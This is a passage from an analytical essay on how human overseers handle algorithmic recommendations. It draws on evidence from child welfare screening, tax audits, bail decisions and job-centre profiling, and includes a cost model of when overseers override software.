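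*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, links officials' use of risk assessment tools to pressures from outside the individual case. Officials have high caseloads and limited resources. They must follow the law under public scrutiny, and the law requires them both to protect public safety and to impose the least restrictive conditions. Only the last of these pressures clearly favours the defendant.

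### Overriding wrong scores in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence that frontline workers can correct a machine comes from Allegheny County's child welfare hotline. Call screeners there decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. If it scores a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above, it labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

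A technical fault then created an experiment that would have been unethical to plan. The software miscalculated some of its inputs, so screeners sometimes saw a wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the scores they should have seen, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's arrival. Screeners had not simply ignored the tool. They investigated 58 per cent of the cases that deserved the mandatory label before the tool arrived, and 71 per cent afterwards.

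The screeners did not follow the software blindly either. They investigated 66 per cent of all the cases it labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference is modest, and more than half of the wrongly labelled families were still investigated, though some of those calls may have justified an investigation for other reasons.

Screeners were better at noticing a child whom the software had wrongly rated as low risk than at sparing a family it had wrongly rated as high risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the rest. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear difference for overstated scores, except in the highest band.

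This matters because a child welfare decision affects both the child and the parents, and their interests can conflict. Fear of blame could explain the pattern, since a screener is more likely to end up in the newspapers for missing a child who is later killed than for sending an unnecessary investigator. But the screeners may have heard something alarming in the call. More than half of the understated cases they investigated in that band led the agency to offer services, against 15 per cent of the others, which suggests that they were responding to real information. They also had the county's records, which still showed the correct data. They had learned to judge cases before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

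Cheng and colleagues studied how the same screeners affected racial disparities. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The figures below are the shares of children whose cases went to investigation, excluding cases where the screener had no choice.

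| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The screeners reduced the gap by 10.8 points compared with what the tool would have done alone, but the gap hardly changed from what it was before the county bought the tool. They kept the tool from making matters worse for Black families, who were still not much better off than before. Using the tool alone would also mean many more investigations, because every child with a high score, 58 per cent of the total, would be investigated. That widens the gap in percentage points, although Black children would still fare relatively worse under the tool alone.

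We can't tell from these data whether screeners or the tool judged more accurately. The tool was 4.5 points ahead in the original analysis, but the screeners were 2 points ahead in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues also warn that the comparison uses the tool's own targets, such as later removal from home, which the screeners were not trying to predict.

The screeners disagreed with the tool, but they also made some effort to understand it. According to research reviewed in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the county told them very little about how it worked. The screeners found it unreliable and made a collaborative "game" of working out what moved the score. This differs from the gaming that Christin describes, because the screeners were trying to learn about the tool.

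*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another American county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, teams could look up a score from 1 to 20, but they didn't have to consult or follow it. They looked it up in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could, showing much more interest in their tool than the Pennsylvania judges showed in theirs.

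Children assessed by teams with the tool had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. Workers with the tool did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Their discussion notes suggest that the score let them concentrate on what had changed instead of searching through family history. They also investigated low-scoring Black children less often than teams without the tool did, with no detectable rise in harm, although Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample. Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool alone would probably have done worse than workers who used it.

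The developers had designed this tool around needs the workers expressed, and it left the decision with them, which may explain why they resisted it so little. The children benefited from how the workers used their discretion.

### When the official knows more, and when the software does

An official who overrules an algorithm also overrules whoever chose it. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, treat this as a principal-agent problem. In their model, a strategic decision-maker, such as a minister, picks an algorithm to serve a social goal, and a practical decision-maker, such as a caseworker, accepts or changes each recommendation. If caseworkers can change any recommendation, the minister has no control over the result.

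Caseworkers can affect who gets help by changing only a few of an algorithm's recommendations. Suppose an agency has 50 training places for 1,000 job seekers, and its algorithm favours people returning to work after caring for children. By changing just 40 recommendations, or 4 per cent, caseworkers can give 20 of the places to different people. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that a minister who ignores such changes can choose the wrong algorithm. A cautious minister would consider the worst outcome that caseworkers' changes could produce under each algorithm, and choose the algorithm whose worst outcome is least bad.

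Whether the public should want officials to give way to an algorithm depends on what the officials know. Senegal has tested this in two parts of its tax system, with opposite results. In the first, tax inspectors chose half of the year's audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. The algorithm looked for anomalies in firms' tax declarations and in third-party data (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, *How To Target Enforcement*, 2021). According to the abstract of the same team's *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (2025), inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits than their own, and the algorithm's audits detected 47 per cent less evasion.

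The team's latest interpretation of the lower completion rate is that inspectors may have used their expertise in a complex task to judge which audits were worth doing. The rate also looks like foot-dragging, and Brockmeyer reported in an earlier abstract that observable differences between the cases could not explain it. Taking the choice of cases away from inspectors did not reduce corruption, which counts against the suspicion that they picked cases for the bribes.

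The size of the inspectors' advantage is much less certain. Another listing of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* reports that the algorithm's selections turned up 89 per cent less evasion, rather than 47 per cent less, and the earlier abstract reported similar amounts for both methods. If the inspectors did find more evasion, the treasury gained from their independence, while some of the firms the algorithm picked avoided an audit they may or may not have deserved.

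The second Senegalese study concerns property tax in Dakar, the capital. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods with more than 41,600 properties to two methods of valuation. Officials used their own judgement in half of the neighbourhoods, while in the other half an algorithm combined satellite images with property features that the officials recorded. The researchers also tried a version of the algorithm that used no information from officials. Certified assessors valued 2,289 properties as a benchmark.

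The algorithm that used officials' records reduced the average valuation error by 45 per cent, and the version without those records reduced it by 56 per cent. Officials had undervalued expensive homes so badly that owners in the top fifth paid an effective tax rate of 1.7 per cent, when the tax code implied 8.6 per cent. Owners in the bottom fifth paid 3.8 per cent, when the code implied 4.4 per cent. With the version that didn't use officials' records, the rate for the top fifth rose to 6.6 per cent.

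Knebelmann and colleagues conclude that the officials undervalued expensive homes because they lacked knowledge, and that collusion with rich owners does not explain the errors. The researchers showed officials photographs of properties and asked for valuations, in a setting where the officials had nothing to gain from a low figure. The officials undervalued the expensive homes just as they did in the field. The gap was also similar whether or not they had met the owner.

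The officials in Dakar supported the use of an algorithm, although their errors in recording some property features made it less accurate. In a police department, a researcher might have taken such errors for data obfuscation. The Dakar officials may have felt they had little to defend, since they were still needed for fieldwork and did valuation badly. However, they were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest homes, particularly when they had met the owner. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest leaving officials in charge of the cheapest fifth if the government's priority is to avoid overtaxing poor owners.

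### How supervisors can undo a system

Supervisors sometimes protect their staff from a new system. In Udaipur district, India, a non-governmental organisation began to record whether government nurses were present at rural health centres, and the government punished the worst absentees. The scheme used no algorithm, but it threatened the nurses' freedom in the same way as software that tracks police patrols. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, found that the scheme worked very well at first, but after a few months the local health administration let nurses claim more and more "exempt days". Eighteen months after it began, the scheme had no effect.

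The nurses gained free days without anyone having to falsify a register or refuse an order, and their supervisors presumably avoided quarrels with people they had to work with. According to J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary from a network of poverty researchers, the case shows how quickly incentives fail when supervisors can choose how to apply them. Patients lost less than one might expect, because the scheme had not brought more of them to the centres even while it worked. On average, a centre had less than one patient at any time.

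A human-review mandate could fail in the same way. An agency might require its overseers to examine every AI-flagged claim, then let managers exempt "routine" claims whenever the queue grows. After a year, managers might be exempting nearly every claim as routine, even though the rule would still be in force.

### Mandates that workers and professions sought for themselves

Workers and professions have also asked legislators to require a human in the process. As signed in December 2024, before lawmakers amended it in 2025, New York's LOADinG Act combined protections for the public and state employees. It barred state agencies from automating decisions such as who receives unemployment benefits unless a human monitored the system, and it protected state workers from losing hours or duties because of AI.

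Supporters of such a law can point to Michigan, where most of the fraud findings MIDAS made on its own were wrong. Critics can reply that a claimant has no obvious interest in how many hours a state employee works. A clause that protects every employee also covers employees who never review AI output, so it would be hard to defend solely as a safety measure.

Guaranteeing caseworkers' jobs could still help claimants indirectly. The Allegheny screeners who noticed wrong scores had learned the job before the software arrived. An agency that dismisses its experienced caseworkers as soon as the software seems reliable may have nobody left who can recognise a mistake. But this is a reason to keep enough skilled people and give them time to check, and guaranteeing every existing post may do neither.

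California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human operator in heavy autonomous trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, saying state regulators already had the authority they needed. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, had campaigned for the bills on grounds of safety and jobs. The safety case is that a fully loaded truck can kill many people if its software fails, and someone in the cab might be able to take over. The industry objected that requiring an operator would remove much of the technology's economic value, and that driverless trucks could prevent crashes caused by tired or distracted drivers.

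A truck operator has a reason to be careful that a benefits reviewer lacks, because a crash may kill the operator too. That care also protects other road users. But the operator may not be able to stay alert for hours while the truck drives itself, and having an operator on board may not save enough lives to justify the cost. The union would want to protect the job either way, so its support for the bills is weak evidence that they would make roads safer.

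Doctors' associations have campaigned for limits on AI in health insurance. The California Medical Association sponsored the state's Physicians Make Decisions Act of 2024, which allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to refuse or reduce care as medically unnecessary. The American Medical Association has also called for human review before insurers deny care. The safety argument is that software may miss something in a patient's history that makes a usually unnecessary treatment essential.

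The doctors who lobby for such laws mostly want to treat patients and get paid for it, and few of them want jobs reviewing claims, though critics might call this job protection too. Their interest matches the patient's unless the treatment is useless or harmful, and it conflicts with that of other policyholders when the treatment costs far more than it is worth. The California law also lets the insurer choose the reviewer, whose incentives may be quite different from those of the doctor who ordered the treatment.

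The law does favour patients in one way, whatever the reviewer's motives, because it requires a human for refusals but lets an insurer approve care automatically. The insurer therefore has to pay for a professional's time to refuse care but not to approve it. A mandate that requires the same review for both gives the affected person no such advantage.

### When the reviewer's interest helps the affected person

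Reviewers who want to keep their role have a reason to seem necessary, and this benefits the people affected by the decisions if reviewers have to show their worth by finding real mistakes. Suppose a welfare agency renews its review team each year only if an independent sample of files shows that the team has corrected wrongful refusals. Reviewers can then protect their jobs by looking for claimants who were wrongly refused by the software. If the law guarantees their jobs, they may still be braver about disagreeing with the agency, but the guarantee gives them no reason to look for wrongful refusals.

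If an agency counts overrides instead of checking whether each one was right, reviewers have a reason to change sound decisions. A claimant whom the software correctly approved could then lose a benefit because a reviewer needed to look useful.

Unions and claimants can agree more easily on workload. A union that wants more members has reason to ask for more reviewers, and claimants are better off when reviewers have more time for each file. Lipsky's doubts about small cuts in caseload still apply, so adding ten reviewers to a department of several hundred might please the union without noticeably helping claimants. Claimants also benefit when reviewers defend their access to original records or their right to telephone claimants, since the Allegheny screeners relied on such sources to notice wrong scores.

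A reviewer's interests diverge from the public's when software does the task better than the reviewer. In Dakar, letting officials value expensive homes would have preserved their discretion but made the tax fall more heavily on poorer owners. Those officials accepted the algorithm, but officials who expect one to reduce their pay or status may not. They would have reason to exaggerate its mistakes and to oppose any trial that might show they were no longer needed.

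Legislators could test the safety argument by adding a clause that ends the mandate if independent trials show that human review no longer prevents harm. A union or profession concerned only with safety should be able to accept that clause, provided it trusts whoever runs the trials. One that wants to keep the posts regardless of the results is also defending jobs. That may be a legitimate aim, but legislators would then have to justify the mandate to claimants and taxpayers as employment policy.

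## What does an overseer gain or lose by overruling the machine?

Many times a day, overseers choose whether to accept the software's recommendation or change it. Accepting it is quick and leaves little trace, while changing it takes longer, puts the overseer's name on the result, and may itself be a mistake. A self-interested overseer would weigh those drawbacks against the risk that someone will later notice an error they approved.

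### A model of the decision

Suppose an overseer in a benefits office has looked at a file and thinks there is a probability π that the AI is wrong. Overriding it costs k in time and paperwork. A mistake costs the overseer B in blame, perhaps a reprimand or a lost promotion, but only if it comes to light. The chance of that is d1 if the overseer wrongly accepted the recommendation and d2 if the overseer wrongly overrode it. Accepting then has an expected cost of π·d1·B, and overriding has an expected cost of k + (1−π)·d2·B. Overriding pays when

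π·d1·B > k + (1−π)·d2·B

which is the same as saying that π must be greater than (k + d2·B) / ((d1 + d2)·B).

In a hypothetical office, an AI recommends refusing certain claims, and we measure the burden on the overseer in units of ten minutes' work. The override form takes twenty minutes, so k is 2. Blame for a mistake is as unpleasant as about two days of extra work, so B is 100. Few refused claimants appeal, and only 5 per cent of wrongful refusals are discovered. The agency's auditors closely check payments made against the AI's advice, and 40 per cent of wrongful payments are discovered. If π is the overseer's estimate of the probability that the AI is wrong, overriding is better for the overseer only when 5π is greater than 2 + 40(1−π). This requires the overseer to be over 93 per cent sure that the AI is wrong, so an overseer who is 90 per cent sure is still better off signing the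 refusal.

If wrongful refusals came to light as often as wrongful payments, the same overseer would need to be only about 53 per cent sure. The table also includes an office where wrongful refusals come to light more often than wrongful payments.

| Chance that a wrongful acceptance comes to light | Chance that a wrongful override comes to light | How sure the overseer must be before overriding |
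|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 93% |
| 40% | 40% | 53% |
| 40% | 5% | 16% |

The natural benchmark is to override a refusal when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be wrong, provided a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment do equal harm. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm, for instance because the claimant then can't pay the rent, the overseer should override once that likelihood passes 25 per cent. But whether the claimant can pay the rent doesn't affect what the overseer personally gains or loses by overriding.

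Harsher punishment barely helps in the first office. Multiplying the blame by ten lowers the threshold for overriding only from 93 to 89 per cent, because the overseer then fears both mistakes more. Eliminating the paperwork also lowers it to 89 per cent. But if the form took fifty minutes or more, overriding would never be worthwhile, even for an overseer who was certain the machine was wrong.

Most people are less selfish than this. If the overseer minds a wrong result, even an undiscovered one, as much as they mind the blame, the threshold in the first office falls from 93 to 58 per cent. Conscience can therefore achieve much of what better visibility would, which may be why offices with lopsided incentives sometimes function tolerably well. But if a wrong result bothers the overseer only a fifth as much as the blame does, the threshold falls only to 73 per cent.

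The model also leaves out the decision to check the file, since it assumes the overseer has already done so. Suppose the AI is wrong in one case in ten and a proper check always reveals the truth. In the first office, a check is worth the overseer's time only if it takes less than three minutes. Where wrongful refusals come to light 40 per cent of the time, it is worth up to 38 minutes. An overseer in the first office may therefore never examine a file closely enough to become 90 per cent sure that the AI is wrong.

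*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the decision to check in more detail. A worker chooses how much of a task to hand to an AI and how hard to verify the output. Early checks catch the obvious errors, while later ones take more effort and find less. The worker's payoff is linear in the share of work handed over, so the best choice is nearly always to hand over all of it or none. A tiny difference in skill at spotting errors can therefore lead one worker to check carefully and another to accept everything, even though neither has automation bias.

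In Huang and colleagues' model, an institution can lose from choices that suit the workers it employs. In their illustrative example, success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the institution, and the institution bears only 30 per cent of the cost of the worker's effort, so it would like more checking than the worker will do. The model assumes perfectly rational workers, though real ones may check out of habit or pride. It also includes only the worker and the institution, so a claimant's losses count only to the extent that the institution treats them as its own.

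### Less time, more approvals

Some of the best evidence on time comes from patent examiners in the United States, who had no AI to overrule. They decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve protection. To refuse an application, an examiner must find a legal ground and write it out. Approval needs almost no justification, so k in the model applies only to refusals. The law also expects examiners to approve an application if they cannot establish a ground for refusing it.

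The Patent Office gives examiners fewer hours per application as they rise through the grades. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14, and each promotion between them cuts the allowance by 10 to 15 per cent. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed some 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications, which supervisors generally assigned at random within each field. As the same examiner moved from GS-7 to GS-14 and the time roughly halved, the share of applications granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. The average share granted over the whole period was 68 per cent.

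The examiners also did less of the work that takes longest. They contributed a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in the patents they issued, which suggests that they searched less. They made fewer objections that an invention was obvious, which an examiner usually has to support by combining several sources. The extra patents were probably weaker. After these promotions, inventors who obtained an American patent were less likely to obtain one for the same invention from the European and Japanese offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application.

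Besides changing how much time examiners have, promotion to the top grades lets them sign off their own work, and they might approve more simply because nobody is checking. But grants also rose at the lower promotions, which bring no such freedom. Growing leniency with age doesn't seem to explain the rise either. In some of their analyses, Frakes and Wasserman found signs that examiners became stricter with each year of experience, then suddenly became more likely to approve when a promotion cut their hours. One junior examiner told consultants hired by the Patent Office, "I'm essentially fighting for my life".

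Here the shortage of time helped applicants and hurt their competitors, who faced patents that should not have been granted. It had this effect only because examiners could approve an application without giving reasons. In a benefits office where the software recommends refusal and the overseer must justify paying, the same shortage would hurt the applicant.

### Forms that ask for reasons on one side

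The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend which migrants' cases staff should act on next, and how. After a year of freedom-of-information requests, the campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials that mention deportations, bail conditions and the settlement scheme for EU citizens. According to its report, *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, so accepting takes less effort. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection, which makes a hasty acceptance harder to correct.

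The Home Office describes the tool differently. It told the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, that IPIC only makes recommendations, that a member of staff considers each one, and that there are no targets for how many to accept or reject. Both accounts can be true, because an official with no target but a long queue still has a reason to prefer the answer that needs no typing. In August 2025 the campaigners complained to the regulator. Their summary, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, refers to "design nudges" and argues that human review may be so limited in some cases that the decisions are solely automated, which would bring them under the British version of Article 22.

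The training materials describe what the form requires, but they don't show how many more recommendations officials would reject if they also had to give a reason for accepting one. Asking for a reason when officials reject a recommendation is still defensible, because it lets a supervisor see whether they did so out of care or prejudice. Kentucky judges have departed from lenient recommendations more often when the defendant was Black. An agency could keep this benefit without nudging officials to accept recommendations by requiring a reason for either choice, or whenever the decision goes against the affected person.

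Poland has a figure, missing in Britain, for how often overseers overrule the machine. In 2014 its job centres began sorting unemployed people into three groups, using a score based on 24 pieces of data. The group decided what help a person could apply for, and the third group, about 30 per cent of the total, got very little. Clerks had the final say, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics showing that they overrode the computer in just under 1 case in 100.

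The main reason given was lack of time, followed by fear of what supervisors would do if someone later questioned the decision. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the software recorded each change to the computer's classification, and that the clerk was supposed to type in a justification. Clerks who agreed with the computer didn't have to justify anything. In the model, Polish clerks faced a high k. They also faced a high d2, because the software marked each override for anyone who wanted to check.

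It is hard to believe that the override rate was only 1 per cent because the computer was nearly always right. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of the job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. The state audit office found it ineffective, and found that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third group. Clerks apparently went along for years with a tool that many of their offices thought useless.

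The override rate may still understate the clerks' influence. Part of the score came from an interview in which the clerk matched the person's answers to a fixed list, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. A sympathetic clerk could choose the option that produced a better result without overriding the computer, and AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to what the unemployed person wanted. This would resemble the gaming that researchers have seen among court clerks. The clerk avoids the form and the record that come with an override, and the system's designers are left believing that the clerk and the computer agreed. The government moved to abolish the scheme after a constitutional court ruling in 2018.

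### Which mistakes come to light

The model's results depend most on the gap between d1 and d2, which agencies rarely choose deliberately. The gap depends on who has a reason to complain and whether they know there is something to complain about.

Canice Prendergast's *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003) starts from the fact that many agencies learn about their mistakes from the people they serve. Complaints expose only errors against the client, because claimants who are wrongly paid keep quiet. Officials who fear complaints therefore have a reason to give clients what they ask for, deserved or not. The last row of the table shows this in the benefits office, where the overseer overrides a refusal on a 16 per cent suspicion that it is wrong and so approves many claims that the software was right to reject.

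Prendergast's agencies notice this and defend themselves. They may ignore some justified complaints, delay decisions, or tilt their investigations against the client, and in his model these unattractive habits can be the best response available. An office could arrive at the first row this way if its managers, worried that soft-hearted overseers were giving money away, audited every payment made against the software's advice but left the refusals alone. The audits would replace the overseers' leniency with a larger bias toward refusing.

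Officials can also respond to complaints by doing less. Prendergast later studied the Los Angeles police, who began to investigate citizens' complaints much more thoroughly in the late 1990s. Arrests fell sharply compared with reported crime, and recovered after the department relaxed the policy a few years later. Officers called the safest way to spend a shift "drive and wave", because hardly anyone complains when an officer decides not to make an arrest.

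Complaints are a weak safeguard when people don't know that software was involved. Michigan's claimants often missed the fraud system's questionnaires. The law behind Poland's profiling gave unemployed people no right to learn how the computer had scored them, though some did complain through the ordinary administrative route. Privacy International says that migrants are not told that IPIC exists. In such places d1 may be close to zero, and a lack of complaints doesn't show whether the overseers are doing well.

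When a judge releases a defendant on bail who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. Detention always looks defensible, because nobody can see whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble if released. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, builds this asymmetry into a model in which judges fear only reputational damage.

Consider a judge who reviews an algorithm's recommendations and wants to avoid visible mistakes. When the algorithm recommends detention, wrongly overriding it is much more conspicuous than wrongly accepting it, so under the invented numbers the judge should be 93 per cent sure before releasing the defendant. When it recommends release, wrongly accepting it is the more conspicuous mistake, and a 16 per cent doubt is enough to send the defendant to jail. Both incentives favour detention, but an override rate averaged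 across the two cases would look healthy because the judge seems to defer to the algorithm in the first and resist it in the second.

In a finding consistent with this, cited by Albright, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that bail judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. The next defendant was no more dangerous, but a lenient decision had become riskier for the judge. Whether judges also lack the skill to improve on an algorithm is a separate question.

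### How a recommendation changes the blame

So far B has been the same whether the overseer wrongly accepts a recommendation or wrongly rejects it. In practice, people have to explain themselves when they reject a recommendation, but can point to it afterwards if they followed it.

Kentucky provides an unusually clean test of whether recommendations protect judges from blame. After an arrest there, a court employee phones a judge within 24 hours and describes the case, and the judge sets bail within a few minutes. From March 2011, a checklist sorted defendants into low, moderate and high risk of missing court or being arrested again. In June, a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without demanding money, but the checklist stayed the same. Albright reasoned that if a recommendation only conveys information, the law should not have affected bail decisions,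 because judges could already hear the risk level. If a recommendation also protects judges from blame, they should have become more lenient.

After the law began recommending release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, such releases rose by 15 percentage points in those groups, from 31 per cent. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Some of the increase could have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law made them part of every bail decision, but Albright estimates that judges were already using them in about 80 per cent of cases. After an allowance for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants close to the border between moderate and high risk. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people arrested for minor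 offences who had no risk factors, whom judges could recognise as low risk without a checklist.

The blame explanation is an inference from this pattern, since nobody measured what the judges were afraid of. The recommendation came from a statute, so some judges may have followed it because they thought they should do what the legislature wanted. Other evidence makes the blame explanation more plausible. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* found through interviews that judges used risk scores strategically to manage competing pressures. In New York, judges routinely announced that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

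If the inference is right, deference did these defendants some good. Suppose the recommendation halves the blame for a release that goes wrong. With the invented numbers, the doubt a judge needs before overriding a recommendation of release then rises from 16 to 28 per cent, closer to 50. The legislature had in effect offset a bias in the judges' incentives by giving them an excuse to release people. A legislature that wanted more people in jail could have set a lower cut-off on the same checklist, giving judges an excuse to detain them.

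Even after the law, though, Kentucky's judges demanded money bail in more than half of the cases where it recommended otherwise. They could override the recommendation with a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk". Polish job-centre clerks, who had to type a justification and answer to a supervisor, overrode 1 per cent of cases. The paperwork probably explains some of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because judges and clerks differ in many other ways, above all in status.

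An overseer who overrules a recommendation can end up worse off than one who never received a recommendation. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a person given low bail went on to kill, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. A school therapist described the same worry about overruling software that rates pupils' risk of self-harm: "you're just going to let them go?"

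Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this worry for doctors in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They gave 2,000 American adults, acting as mock jurors, a story in which an AI system recommends standard or unusual care, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient comes to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more kindly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no comparable protection. A cautious doctor would conclude that it is safest to give standard care with the AI's agreement.

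Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Roughly three-quarters sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed. If the AI had missed it too, or if there was no AI, the share was between half and two-thirds. Participants who learned how often the AI raised false alarms tended to be more forgiving. This suggests that hospitals could inexpensively help protect radiologists by recording the false-alarm rate and having it ready for court.

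A radiologist who fears such a jury will accept the AI's alarms and order more scans. This is good for patients with a real tumour but bad for the larger number who get an unnecessary biopsy and will probably never know it was unnecessary.

Mock jurors read a short account of a case, hear no expert witnesses and do not deliberate, so the percentages would be a poor guide to real verdicts. Most overseers will never face a jury. A benefits reviewer answers to a supervisor, and perhaps to a newspaper. If supervisors and journalists react as the jurors did, the model's threshold for overriding rises substantially. Suppose they halve the blame for a mistake when the reviewer followed the software. Where each kind of mistake is discovered 40 per cent of the time, the threshold rises from 53 to 70 per cent. In the first office, where wrongful refusals stay hidden, it rises from 93 to almost 99 per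 cent.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An operator who serves as a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

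One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was shut, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators received much of the blame. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic, which killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so a confused crew had to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little practice. The crew made serious errors, but Elish argues that automation had helped create the situation in which they made them, and that public accounts of the crash focused on the pilots.

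Kentucky's judges could shift blame more easily than Elish's operators. The judges could point to a published recommendation that elected legislators had put into law. An operator who blames the machine faces a manufacturer with lawyers and an employer who can reply that watching the machine was the operator's job. Vendors make the same argument. When researchers found racial bias in an algorithm that helped to select patients for extra care, its developer answered that the recommendation was "just one of many data elements". Albright's results weaken that defence, because Kentucky's judges also had plenty of other information and the recommendation still influenced their decisions. The results also support Green's warning about accountability shifting onto low-level staff.

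Overseers therefore have to guess how blame will be assigned after a failure. If they expect their employer to defend the software, following it is safe. If they expect the employer to say that a human made the final decision, following it is risky too, and they may try to avoid the choice by, for example, sending every awkward file to a supervisor. Neither guess has much to do with whether the claimant deserves the money.

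### When fear of blame makes overseers check

Blame gives an overseer a reason to check only if checking reduces the blame. Suppose two reviewers each approve a false accusation of fraud. One phoned the claimant and compared the wage records, but the employer had supplied wrong figures. The other clicked "approve" after four seconds. If the agency disciplines them equally, fear of discipline gives the first reviewer no reason to check the next case. Elish's operators were in roughly this position, since more diligence might not have saved them from blame. An agency that excuses reviewers who documented a check gives them a reason to make one. It also gives them a reason to document checks they didn't make, so someone has to read some of the records.

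The size of the blame matters more where both mistakes are equally visible. If each comes to light 40 per cent of the time and the blame is only 10, the overseer must be 75 per cent sure the machine is wrong before overriding it. Raising the blame to 100 lowers that threshold to 53 per cent, so fear of blame pushes the overseer towards the right answer here. In the lopsided office, an overseer facing blame of 10 would never override. Raising the blame to 100 brings the threshold to 93 per cent, and further increases barely lower it.

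*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed psychology experiments in which people had to justify their judgements. People thought harder when they knew in advance that they would have to explain how they reached a decision to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. When they knew the audience's views, they tended to agree with them. A supervisor who asks for an explanation only when a reviewer departs from the software shows that they favour the software's answer, which probably makes the reviewer more likely to accept it.

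Professional tennis shows both effects, though there the machine overrules the human. In *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, Almog and colleagues (2024) studied umpires before and after tournaments allowed Hawk-Eye, a camera system, to overturn their calls in front of the crowd. The umpires made fewer mistakes overall, so the prospect of public correction seems to have made them more careful. They also began to call more balls in, which replaced some wrong "out" calls with wrong "in" calls, because wrongly calling a ball out was more embarrassing.

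An agency can make its overseers less afraid to override the machine by changing what it audits. Suppose an overseer in the first office handles 1,000 files a month, accepting 950 recommendations and overriding 50, and that mistakes come to light only through audits. The auditors now reread about 48 of the acceptances and 20 of the overrides. If they reread 5 per cent of each instead, they would read about 50 files rather than 68, and the overseer's threshold for overriding would fall from 93 to 70 per cent.

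Auditing only 5 per cent of acceptances would not make overseers more diligent. They would act more readily on a suspicion but have no more reason to look for one, because a check would still be worth no more than three minutes of their time. Rereading 20 per cent of both kinds of decision would lower the threshold to 55 per cent and make a check worth up to 18 minutes. It would also mean auditing 200 files a month for each overseer, in an agency that probably bought the software to save staff time.

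## When the employer's interest and the affected person's conflict, which do overseers follow?

Employers decide the caseload, the forms and the discipline, so they control most of the deterrents to overriding a machine. An overseer with no strong feelings about either side would therefore tend to favour the employer. Researchers rarely observe someone choosing between an employer's profit and a stranger's fair treatment, so it is hard to know how many overseers do this. The largest experiment on the subject comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service.

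### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

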